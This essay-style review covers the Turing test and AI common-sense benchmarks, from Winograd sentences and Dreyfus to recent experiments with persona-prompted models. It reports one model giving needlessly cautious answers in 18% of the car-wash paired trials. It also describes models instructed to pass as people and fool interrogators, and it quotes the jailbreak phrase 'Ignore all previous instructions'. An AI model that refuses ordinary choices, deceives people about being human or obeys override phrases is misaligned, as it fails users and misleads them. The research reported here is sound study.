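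Newer models do better. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, had human translators translate the 1,767 test items into Estonian and adapt them to local culture. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7% in English and 93.7% in Estonian, compared with a human score of 94% in English. The Estonian sentences were new, so the model could not have memorized those exact sentences. OpenAI's GPT-5, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, scored about 83% in both languages, and Llama 3.1 scored 84% in English and 78% in Estonian. The translators also found that 89 of the English items, or 5%, were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so differences of a few points near the top are hard to interpret.

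### Testing and repair

Kassan's complaints about testing have held up better than his arithmetic. He noted that a grid of 8 × 8 black or white squares can show 2^64 different patterns, about 18 billion billion, so nobody can test even a small network on every input. For the 127 million light-sensitive cells of a human eye, the number of possible inputs has more than 38 million digits.

Taken alone, this argument would also count against ordinary programs. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, yet engineers rely on it without trying every pair, because they have an exact specification of the right answer and can read the code to see why it works. Kassan's better point was that a learned network has no such specification and no code that explains its answers. Its makers can say only that it should learn a pattern or behave like some natural system, and nobody can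 trace a wrong answer to a faulty line.

His further claim that there is "no way to 'fix' it" went too far, because engineers can retrain a network. An early language model called BERT scored about 60% on the Winograd sentences without extra training, and 72.5% after training on similar material. But a higher score doesn't show whether the network has learned the relevant fact or only a pattern that happens to suit the test.

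A puzzle that spread on social media in February 2026 shows the problem. Someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive? Most language models answered "walk", although the car has to be there. In a follow-up with 53 models, only five answered correctly every time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that even "drive" is weak evidence of understanding, because a model might tend to answer "drive" regardless of the situation. To address this, they use Winograd's technique of changing a small detail. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, the right answer becomes "walk", and a model that understands the situation should switch.

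They built 100 such pairs, had people check them, and ran ten models. Each model's score was the share of trials in which it respected the hidden requirement when there was one, minus the share in which it acted on the requirement when there was none. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always gives the cautious answer scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, which would look flawless on an ordinary test, but it also gave the cautious answer in 18% of trials where there was no requirement, so it scored 0.82. Human raters scored 0.87, which is slightly inflated because their ratings had also decided which pairs to keep. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, by a very small margin. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61.

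Li and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by changing the instructions. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a separate set of ordinary questions, but its score on the paired questions fell slightly, by 0.04. They had planned twelve such comparisons in advance, across three prompts and four models, and one showed an improvement.

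## Why did others hold that a machine could never converse like a person?

Kassan thought the job was too big for programmers. Other sceptics thought the nature of human conversation made it impossible, even with more programmers or bigger computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that conversation takes skill that nobody can write down as rules, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor thought that it takes a body and experiences to talk about. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith based their argument on the mathematics of complex systems. More recently, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published a proof that no machine can feasibly learn human-like behaviour from data.

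### Dreyfus and the second kite

Dreyfus began criticizing AI in the mid-1960s, when most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. According to Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon supposed that a brain and a suitably programmed computer work alike at some level of abstraction, though they are built quite differently. If so, programmers could hope to find the mind's rules and write them down.

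Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, a lecture at the University of Houston, used a children's story from the AI researcher Eugene Charniak to show where symbolic AI goes wrong. Penny and Janet are buying presents for Jack's birthday. Janet chooses a kite, but Penny objects that Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". By grammar alone, "it" should refer to the last kite mentioned, the one Jack already owns, but any four-year-old knows that Janet would have to return the new one.

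A programmer could add the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but the rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. The exceptions have exceptions too, since a child can have too many marbles. It is also unclear where in the program the rule belongs, because it isn't really about birthdays, toys or gifts. Marvin Minsky of MIT once thought that common sense would take about 100,000 facts. A generation later, according to Dreyfus, he considered AI the hardest problem that science had ever taken on. (Cyc had ten times as many axioms by 1995, and that wasn't enough either.)

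Dreyfus explained the failure by describing five stages of acquiring a skill. A novice driver shifts gear when the speedometer reads 10. An advanced beginner listens for the strain in the engine. A competent driver has goals and sees what matters to them, such as the road surface on an off-ramp rather than the passengers' comfort. A proficient driver feels that the car is going too fast and then works out what to do. An expert responds without having to work it out. Similarly, a chess grandmaster recognizes thousands of patterns and can play well while doing mental arithmetic. An expert who has to state rules for a programmer can only give the kind that beginners use, so the program performs like a beginner.

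The chess example was already awkward in January 1998, because Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov eight months earlier. Deep Blue won largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which no grandmaster does. A machine can evidently beat an expert without acquiring skill the way the expert did.

To apply to machines in general, Dreyfus's argument must assume that people who use skill or common sense are not following rules, and that a computer can only follow rules. It doesn't follow that a computer can't have skill or common sense, because "rules" means something different in each assumption. Turing had pointed this out in his 1950 paper, where he distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", which a person can consciously obey, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", which hold whether or not the person knows them. People may have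 no complete set of rules of conduct and still be subject to laws of behaviour. Likewise, a computer must follow its program, but the program doesn't have to contain any rule that a driver or a shopper would recognize.

A computer running a neural network follows fixed rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but nobody gives it a rule about kites. The argument in the Houston lecture therefore doesn't apply to such networks, and a grandmaster who recognizes thousands of patterns sounds rather like one. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* describes how researchers on robots and neural networks rediscovered some of his ideas in the 1980s, which the field had at first ridiculed. In 2007 Dreyfus said of his old opponents, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." He had a good claim to have won the dispute about handwritten rules.

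But Dreyfus did not accept neural networks as the solution. He criticised them in a long new introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of his best-known book. The book also has chapters on the role of the body in intelligent behaviour and on how human needs shape a situation, and those themes apply to networks. If people see what is relevant because they have bodies and want things, then a network that has no body and wants nothing should keep missing what is relevant, however it learned.

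That can be tested with sentences like the one about Jack's kite. A machine with no body or needs should do badly on them, and language models now do about as well as people, as the results on the Winograd sentences and their successors show. Most models did miss the point of the car-wash puzzle in February 2026, so the problem of relevance hasn't gone away. But it now looks like a source of errors that engineers can reduce, and Dreyfus needed it to be a barrier. (Scores on written puzzles tell us nothing about physical skills such as driving.)

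Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT and an early critic of Dreyfus, was more concerned with how Dreyfus argued than with whether he was right. Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* reproduces a reply in which Papert called the conclusions banal and said that taxi drivers and his Aunt Agatha held them just as firmly. He complained that people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions.

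### Kapor on having a body and a life

In 2002 Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, could imagine a machine with a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission test, or one that wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. (A computer did win *Jeopardy!* in 2011.) He thought conversation was different because the judge may ask about anything in human experience. His main argument goes as follows:

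1. People talk from the experience of having a body, surroundings, feelings and self-awareness.
2. A computer has none of these, so it has no human experiences.
3. Without human experiences, a computer can't fool a smart judge who sets out to expose it by asking about them.
4. Therefore a computer can't pass the test.

Kapor's argument depends mostly on its third premise, which he supported with a claim about learning. Kurzweil expected machines to acquire their knowledge by reading scanned books. Kapor answered that people learn mainly by experience and that most of what they know about bodies, perceptions and emotions is tacit, meaning that they have never put it into words. Because this knowledge is not in books, a machine that had read a whole library would still lack it, and the judge would notice.

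Kurzweil (2002) answered each of Kapor's points in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*. He argued that machines will have bodies too, in real or virtual reality. He considered responding properly to emotion the most complex thing that people do, but said scientists can study how the brain does it and build machines that work the same way. On consciousness, he argued that the test measures performance, so a machine needs only the abilities that go with self-awareness, such as forming a model of itself and of other people. He found Kapor's point about book learning the most compelling, but replied that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by watching them interact over the web.

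Kurzweil's one concession was that a machine has a different history from a person, so it must invent a human one. An invented history is harder to defend than a real one, even for people, so he concluded that a machine would have to be more intelligent than a human to pass as one.

The reply about consciousness is the strongest of these because it separates what the test measures from what Kapor cared about. The reply about bodies is based on the premise that a machine needs something like human experience and will be given it. This concedes too much, because the language models that now do well in Turing tests have no bodies and learned mostly from text.

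Kurzweil could have pointed out that the judge sees only typed words. If a piece of knowledge can't be put into words, the human witness can't type it either, so the judge can't use it to tell the human from the machine. People also talk convincingly about things they have never experienced, as when a novelist who has never been to war writes a believable soldier.

Kapor has a fair answer to this, which is that tacit knowledge can show up indirectly when a judge asks something that nobody has written about, such as whether a wet bar of soap would stay on a tilted book. A person imagines the soap sliding, but a machine has to work out the answer from what people have written about soap, books and slopes, which may not be enough. The car-wash puzzle was a question of this kind, and most models got it wrong. Yet the best model, with no experience of washing a car, did about as well as the human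 raters on the paired versions.

It would count against Kapor's view if a computer without a body passed for a person while determined judges asked about physical and emotional life. Researchers have observed part of this. With a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 had only a made-up life to talk about, yet interrogators chose it over a real person in most of their five-minute games. This refutes the idea that a machine without human experiences can't pass for someone who has them. It doesn't show whether the machine could fool the smart, suspicious judge Kapor described. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) would give that judge two hours with each candidate.

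### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Kapor thought it impossible to foresee when, or even if, a machine would pass. Landgrebe and Smith (2022) went further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They reasoned that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run inside a computer.

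In a complex dynamic system, many parts act on one another and keep changing. Small differences can grow into large ones, and equations that describe the system now may not describe it later. Conversation seems to work the same way, because what people say depends on their state, and every remark changes the other speaker's state.

In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. The university contrasted the book with Elon Musk's 2020 statement that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. Landgrebe and Smith were right about that deadline. The book also impressed the reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, who chose it for a review contest after looking for the best book-length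 case against imminent, world-ending AI that engaged with the technical issues.

Modeling a system can mean predicting exactly what it will do or only imitating it believably. Weather is too complex for any forecaster to say whether it will rain in a given town a year from today, but it is fairly easy to write a program that invents a year of weather that people who live there would find believable. Similarly, nobody can calculate what a particular person will say next, but a machine in a Turing test only has to say something that a person might say.

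If Landgrebe and Smith's second premise rules out only exact models, it may well be true, but it doesn't show that a machine can't converse like a person. If it also rules out imitations good enough to fool people, it assumes what they need to prove. Facts about the brain don't help them here, because developers fit a language model to what people write, not to how the brain works.

The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), appeared after language models had become famous and keeps the same core argument. Landgrebe and Smith maintain that their arguments already apply to ChatGPT and similar systems. They also ask why, after more than 50 years of AI, talking to the bank's computer on the telephone is still so unsatisfactory. The complaint is fair, but telephone menus are poor evidence of what the best machines can do in conversation.

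The book's main claim is about intelligence as a whole, so only a machine that equals people across the full range of what they can do would refute it. Nobody has yet demonstrated one. The claim about conversation is easier to test, because it fails if people can't tell a machine from a person. That has happened in short typed conversations, but not in the speech tests that Li and Gao's team ran.

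### A proof about learning from data

Sceptics had appealed to limits on computing time before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a mind has to solve the "frame problem", which is roughly working out which of its beliefs a change in the world affects. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, observes that this problem is intractable in general, but nobody claims people always solve it exactly. A machine meant to resemble people wouldn't have to either.

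van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, avoided this difficulty by asking for very little accuracy. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and has every advantage. The data are perfect. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person does exist, and the only problem is to find it.

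Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. There is a fixed set of possible behaviours, *B*, and in each situation some of them, *B_s*, are things that a person might do. The engineer sees as many examples of situations and human behaviours as desired, drawn from a distribution *D*, which specifies how likely each combination is. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, such that

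Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the score for choosing a behaviour at random. The last term, ε(*n*), is the margin by which the program must beat that score. It may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. With two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, random choice scores 50%. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², 50.01% is enough. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that also shrinks no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*.

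According to the "Ingenia theorem", this task is intractable, which means that no method can finish it in polynomial time. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰.

The proof connects learning to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies pairs, each consisting of a string and a binary digit, and promises that either some short, fast program predicts the digit from the string every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable.

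Now suppose that a fast learning method for Dr. Ingenia's task existed. Anyone could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the digits as behaviours, and run the learning method on the pairs.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh pairs.
3. Repeat both steps enough times and keep the program that scores best.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

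Every step is fast, so the whole procedure would solve an intractable puzzle quickly. That is a contradiction, so the learning method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues drew strong conclusions. They called any AI that engineers might build within the next few decades a "decoy" at best, and thought it astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind or even a single capacity such as language. They also rejected the claim of some AI companies that human-level AI is inevitable, since anyone who makes that claim needs a method that is sure to work in a realistic time.

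### Does the proof concern human behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that *D* is the distribution of human behaviour when Dr. Ingenia's task is introduced, but can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly in the proof. Step 1 above depends on this broader definition, because the pairs in the puzzle need not have anything to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on those pairs, in which case it would not solve the puzzle and there would be no contradiction. The proof does show that no method can quickly learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists had accepted since the 1980s.

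Guerzhoy argued that the proof must contain an error by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection on which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey grammar. A learning method can use these regularities if it has a suitable "inductive bias", a built-in tendency to try some patterns before others. Children show that such a bias can be enough. They learn to talk and act like people from far fewer words than a language model is trained on, presumably because they are born with brains suited to the task. If the theorem covered human behaviour and every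 method of learning it, it would be hard to explain how children learn it.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains every kind of pattern, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including ones designed to scramble information beyond recovery. Guerzhoy answered that if the data include the written intermediate steps, the procedure may be easy to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning fails for a reason unrelated to intelligence. He claimed only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human behaviour. The journal that published the theorem, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, published his objection in 2026.

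Guerzhoy later added an argument from evolution, which is that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the usual assumptions about intractability are false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This argument is suggestive but weaker than his first objection, because intractability describes how the resources needed grow as a problem gets larger. Evolution had to solve the problem at only one size and had billions of years to do it.

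### What the theorem assumes

The theorem also rests on an unproven assumption. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class that a computer can solve quickly. Perfect-vs-Chance is "NP-hard", which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Because the four-step procedure uses random samples and has a small chance of error, the contradiction arises only if some problem in NP can't be solved quickly even by a method like that. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and most computer scientists believe both.

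In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether *n* switches can be set to true or false to meet a list of conditions that each involve three switches. It held that the time needed grows exponentially, roughly by a fixed factor for each extra switch. The time is now known to grow more slowly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

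The refutation does not invalidate the Ingenia theorem. The exponential time hypothesis implied that P ≠ NP, but P and NP can differ even though the hypothesis is false, because some functions grow faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Suppose a problem with *n* switches took 2 to the power of √*n* steps. That is far less than exponential, yet with 10,000 switches, a computer that does a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. In early December 2026, P versus NP was still open, and so was the assumption that the theorem needs.

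The refutation does weaken one conclusion that van Rooij and colleagues drew. They wrote that learning human behaviour at realistic complexity must use astronomical resources, and that any AI will be wrong in exponentially many situations. A proof that a task takes more than polynomial time doesn't establish how much more. The exponential time hypothesis was a standard way to fill that gap, but it can no longer be used.

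Experiments can refute the claim that the theorem describes human conversation, though not the theorem itself. Under the theorem, a program succeeds if it behaves like a person slightly more often than random choice would. Random choice produces gibberish in typed conversation, so any chatbot that usually replies sensibly does far better. Yet van Rooij and colleagues wrote that existing AIs fail to meet even this standard.

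Van Rooij and colleagues also predicted that rigorous, unbiased testing would quickly reveal that an AI behaves differently from people. A machine that stayed human-like in such tests would count against their prediction. Jones and Bergen's experiments provide some evidence of this kind, since interrogators could compare the machine directly with a real person, and ELIZA's low score showed that the interrogators were paying attention. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Unless they specify in advance which test would be critical enough, they can dismiss any success by calling the test weak.

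## Do adults mistake AI for a person after a few minutes of talk?

Adults now often mistake a machine for a person after five minutes of typed conversation if someone has given the machine a persona. Jones and Bergen's interrogators judged the best machine, rather than the real person, to be human in nearly three out of four games. Programmers needed about sixty years to reach this result, and from the beginning they relied on giving the machine a suitable persona.

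### Characters with an excuse

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the 1960s. The program searched the user's input for a keyword and used a stored pattern to turn the user's words into a reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. In its best-known script, DOCTOR, it played a psychotherapist. The role suited the program because a therapist can answer one question with another and doesn't have to know anything about the world. Some users still thought the program understood them, and researchers now call this the ELIZA effect. A later program, Kenneth Colby's PARRY, played a paranoid patient, so a hostile or irrelevant answer was in character.

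In 1990 the businessman Hugh Loebner offered money for a program that could pass the Turing test. At his contests, expert judges exchanged typed messages with people and programs and tried to guess which was which. No program passed in about three decades. Biever (2023) reports in *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* that the contests stopped after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out.

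The program Eugene Goostman did better at a separate event in 2014, persuading ten of thirty judges that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. If two of those ten had decided otherwise, it would have scored 27% and missed the organisers' 30% mark. With so few judges, a program that fools 20% of people in the long run, or one that fools 50%, could fairly easily fool ten of thirty by chance.

The persona helped because a mistake counts against a witness only if a real person in that position would be unlikely to make it. Suppose a chatbot misses the point of a question half the time, and an adult native speaker does so one time in fifty. A single miss then multiplies the odds that the witness is a machine by 25. If the witness is supposed to be a boy writing in a foreign language, who might miss the point one time in four, the same miss only doubles the odds. (The numbers are invented, but the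 reasoning holds for any numbers like them.)

In Elaph's *معركة خاسرة" للبشرية.. كيف أصبح التمييز بين الإنسان والروبوت شبه مستحيل؟* (2026), the philosopher Markus Pantsar says the chatbot did not play the game fairly. That is a little strong, because Turing allowed the machine to use tricks and never said which person it had to imitate. But Pantsar is right that the score is weak evidence of how well the program could converse.

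### One partner at a time

In 2023, the online game "Human or Not?" paired players with either a person or a language model for a two-minute chat. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports that players correctly identified the models 60% of the time. Their 40% error rate was well above Turing's 30%, but two minutes allows only a few short messages.

The 2024 experiment that gave that paper its title used five-minute conversations and had better controls. The researchers recruited 500 people online and randomly divided them into five groups. One group served as human witnesses. Another group questioned them, and the other three questioned GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, and ELIZA respectively. Each interrogator played only once, so nobody could improve with practice.

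Interrogators judged real people to be human in 67% of games, GPT-4 in 54%, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. The researchers counted GPT-4's score as a pass because it wasn't significantly different from 50%, while ELIZA's was clearly lower.

The title claims too much, though. Interrogators judged people to be human in 67% of their games and GPT-4 to be human in 54%, a statistically significant difference. They were right about GPT-4 in only 46% of its games, but if half of the partners had been GPT-4 and half had been people, they would have been right about 57% of the time overall, which is poor but better than chance. The sample was also small enough that the true rate at which GPT-4 was judged human could have been anything from 44% to 63%.

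The researchers gave GPT-4 a persona too, a young person who wrote very little, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game seriously. In the prompt, they also instructed the model not to seem too knowledgeable, especially about languages and mathematics. Before each game they added a common American name and a home city.

Interrogators could easily misread a clue. One was completely certain that GPT-4 was human because it seemed to have taken a while to google Addis Ababa, but the researchers had programmed a delay into its messages. Another was completely certain that a real person was a machine because the person replied slowly and wouldn't name the place where they grew up.

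### A person and a machine side by side

Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party test. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published them, with a further experiment, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators had detected older language models more than 90% of the time.

The five-minute games had 284 participants: 126 psychology students from UC San Diego, with an average age of 21, and 158 people with an average age of 39 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to both witnesses on a split screen. Neither witness could see the other's conversation, and nobody could send two messages in a row or a message longer than 300 characters. At the end the interrogator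 picked the human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason, but didn't learn whether they were right.

After exclusions there were 1,023 games. A typical conversation had only eight messages, so the interrogator sent each witness about four.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with the persona prompt and with the plain one. They also tested ELIZA, and GPT-4o with the plain prompt. They had chosen the persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. The reported scores come from new games, so picking the best candidates beforehand didn't inflate them.

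| Machine | Win rate, students | Win rate, online participants | Win rate, all | At least 30%? | At least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | Yes | No |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | No | No |
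| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | No | No |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 passes both marks in both groups. Llama passes both marks overall but scores 45% among the students, short of the 50% mark. Jones and Bergen count that as a pass because it wasn't significantly below chance.

The choice of threshold matters most for the models without a persona. GPT-4.5's 36% meets the 30% in Turing's forecast but is well below 50%, so a reporter could truthfully call the result a success or a failure. Even meeting the 30% threshold is uncertain, because the score among students was only 28% and, with just 141 games in all, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 44%.

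Jones and Bergen announced in advance that a machine would pass if its win rate wasn't significantly below 50% and interrogators could still identify ELIZA. A rule like this is easier to satisfy in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 without a persona scored 42% in 76 games against online participants, and with that many games any score above about 41% is not significantly below 50%. Jones and Bergen reasonably decline to call this a robust pass, since the same model clearly failed with the students.

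None of this affects the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona, which scored significantly above 50% in both groups. Careless interrogators can't explain its 73% score either, because guessing would produce a score near 50%.

### Can a machine be more human than people?

If interrogators couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it as the human about half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they evidently noticed some difference but took it for a sign of humanity. Llama, at 56%, came closer to being indistinguishable from a person.

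Jones and Bergen replied to this objection that people differ too, and that if two real people competed as witnesses, one might regularly win because of their personality or way of writing. Interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and of an AI, so a machine can beat a real person by seeming more like their idea of a person or less like their idea of an AI. They also suggested that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

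That reply seems right to me as far as deception goes, but it does change what the result means.

The score depends on what interrogators in 2025 expected of an AI, and it could fall as they learn what to look for. But why they get it wrong does not matter for the practical question of whether people can spot the machine. Jones told Elaph that it is hard to argue the models failed when people judged them to be human more often than they did the actual humans.

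Interrogators chose ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time, at least as often as they chose the far more capable GPT-4o with the plain prompt. This shows how much their expectations of AI matter. Some who chose ELIZA explained that it was sarcastic, or that an AI wouldn't be so rude. They were used to polite, helpful chatbots, so ELIZA didn't look like AI to them.

### What the persona does

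Goostman's persona made the program's limited abilities seem excusable. Language models have the opposite problem, because their answers are too knowledgeable, neat and helpful to pass as a person's. The persona hides this by making the answers brief, casual and ignorant. In UC San Diego's account of the research, Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not by displaying knowledge.

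Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The plain prompt told it to appear human but didn't say how. Bergen's explanation is that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do it.

One could object that whoever wrote the prompt then deserves part of the credit for passing. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instruction, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a persona prompt. Both points are fair. The prompt's author also can't script the conversation without knowing what the interrogator will ask. But the objection does limit what the result shows about the model's own judgement, and the way to answer it is to let the model write the prompt.

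### Which questions helped

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50%. A game could fall into several categories. In 19% they asked the witness outright whether it was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. The standard example is "Ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried either approach, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators, so the numbers don't prove that the tricks work.

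Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. This counts against Kapor's expectation that questions about bodily and emotional life would expose a machine that had neither. Jones and Bergen point out that training text is full of descriptions of falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so a model has plenty to imitate. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, and those who asked about logic or mathematics 78%. The two experiments differed in format as well as in models, so it isn't clear that the machines' improvement explains the change.

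Interrogators mostly explained their verdicts by the witness's manner. They mentioned style, such as a typo or a "human" choice of words, in 27% of cases, and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Many could only say that one witness felt right. Verdicts were more accurate when interrogators considered how directly a witness handled questions, or noticed that a witness didn't know something any AI should know, which suggested a human.

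Every machine fooled the students less often than the online participants, by margins of 6 to 21 points. The students asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the online participants asked more about emotions and more often invited the witness to say something taboo. But the choice of questions can't fully explain the gap, because the students did better with nearly every type. Neither age, knowledge of language models, nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy consistently across the two groups.

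### A Finnish test with a prompt by the model

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona. They told it that they were organizing a Turing test and asked for a prompt for the machine witness. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who writes briefly, sometimes forgets details or dodges a question, and avoids lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. The researchers used this prompt and added only an instruction about the length of each answer.

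The researchers expected the machine to fail because models have seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a great deal from the formal written language. Finns also use AI a lot, so they might recognize its style. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

In May 2026, 36 people completed the test, each acting as a judge and as a human witness for someone else. A judge sent the same question to a person and to the machine, saw both answers together and said which was human. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Seventeen verdicts were right, sixteen were wrong and three were too uncertain to count either way.

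The machine passed by the researchers' rule, because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. But there were only 36 verdicts, so the results are also compatible with judges who are right about two times in three, which is close to the 70% in Turing's forecast. The software also helped the machine, because it gave it the length of the human's answer and instructed it to match that length. Judges typically asked only about five questions, but the games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, so this was not a test of a few minutes' talk.

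The experiment weakens Bergen's suggestion that models can't work out how to seem human, because ChatGPT 5.2 produced a workable plan when asked for one. But ChatGPT 5.2 is newer than GPT-4.5, and nobody ran it with a plain prompt in the same test, so it is hard to say how much the plan contributed.

In 23 rounds, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as evidence that a witness was human. Two of those judgements were correct and fifteen were wrong, while in the other six the judge was undecided. One judge, who had asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves, chose an answer because it lacked a comma and used "mee", a spoken form of the verb "to go". In earlier games of this kind, where people imitated members of another group, language had been the most reliable clue. Here it misled judges who assumed that a machine couldn't write casual Finnish.

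Judges did somewhat better when they considered what the witnesses revealed about themselves, such as memories and tastes, or looked for known habits and limits of language models. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but wasn't convincing about fear or the discipline of training. That result fits Kapor's view better, since a judge who has practiced an activity may be able to ask about experiences that few people have written down.

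### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. It included 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, but most of the tests did not involve conversation. In those, the judges looked at image captions, word associations, names of colors, lists of objects in a picture or records of eye movements, and said whether a person or a machine had produced them.

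*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the preprint of the same study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports 11,265 judgements about conversation, fewer than one in six of the study's judgements. For these, 504 judges read between 3 and 24 messages of a finished conversation and labelled each speaker as human or machine. The conversations were between two people, two machines, or a person and a machine.

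The judges recognized people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, so overall they were right about 57% of the time. The 2024 experiment implies almost exactly the same figure for GPT-4. The machines were mostly older models, including GPT-3 and Meta's BlenderBot, and they needed less skill to do this well because nobody was trying to expose them. The speakers kept to topics such as films or sport, and the judges couldn't ask questions.

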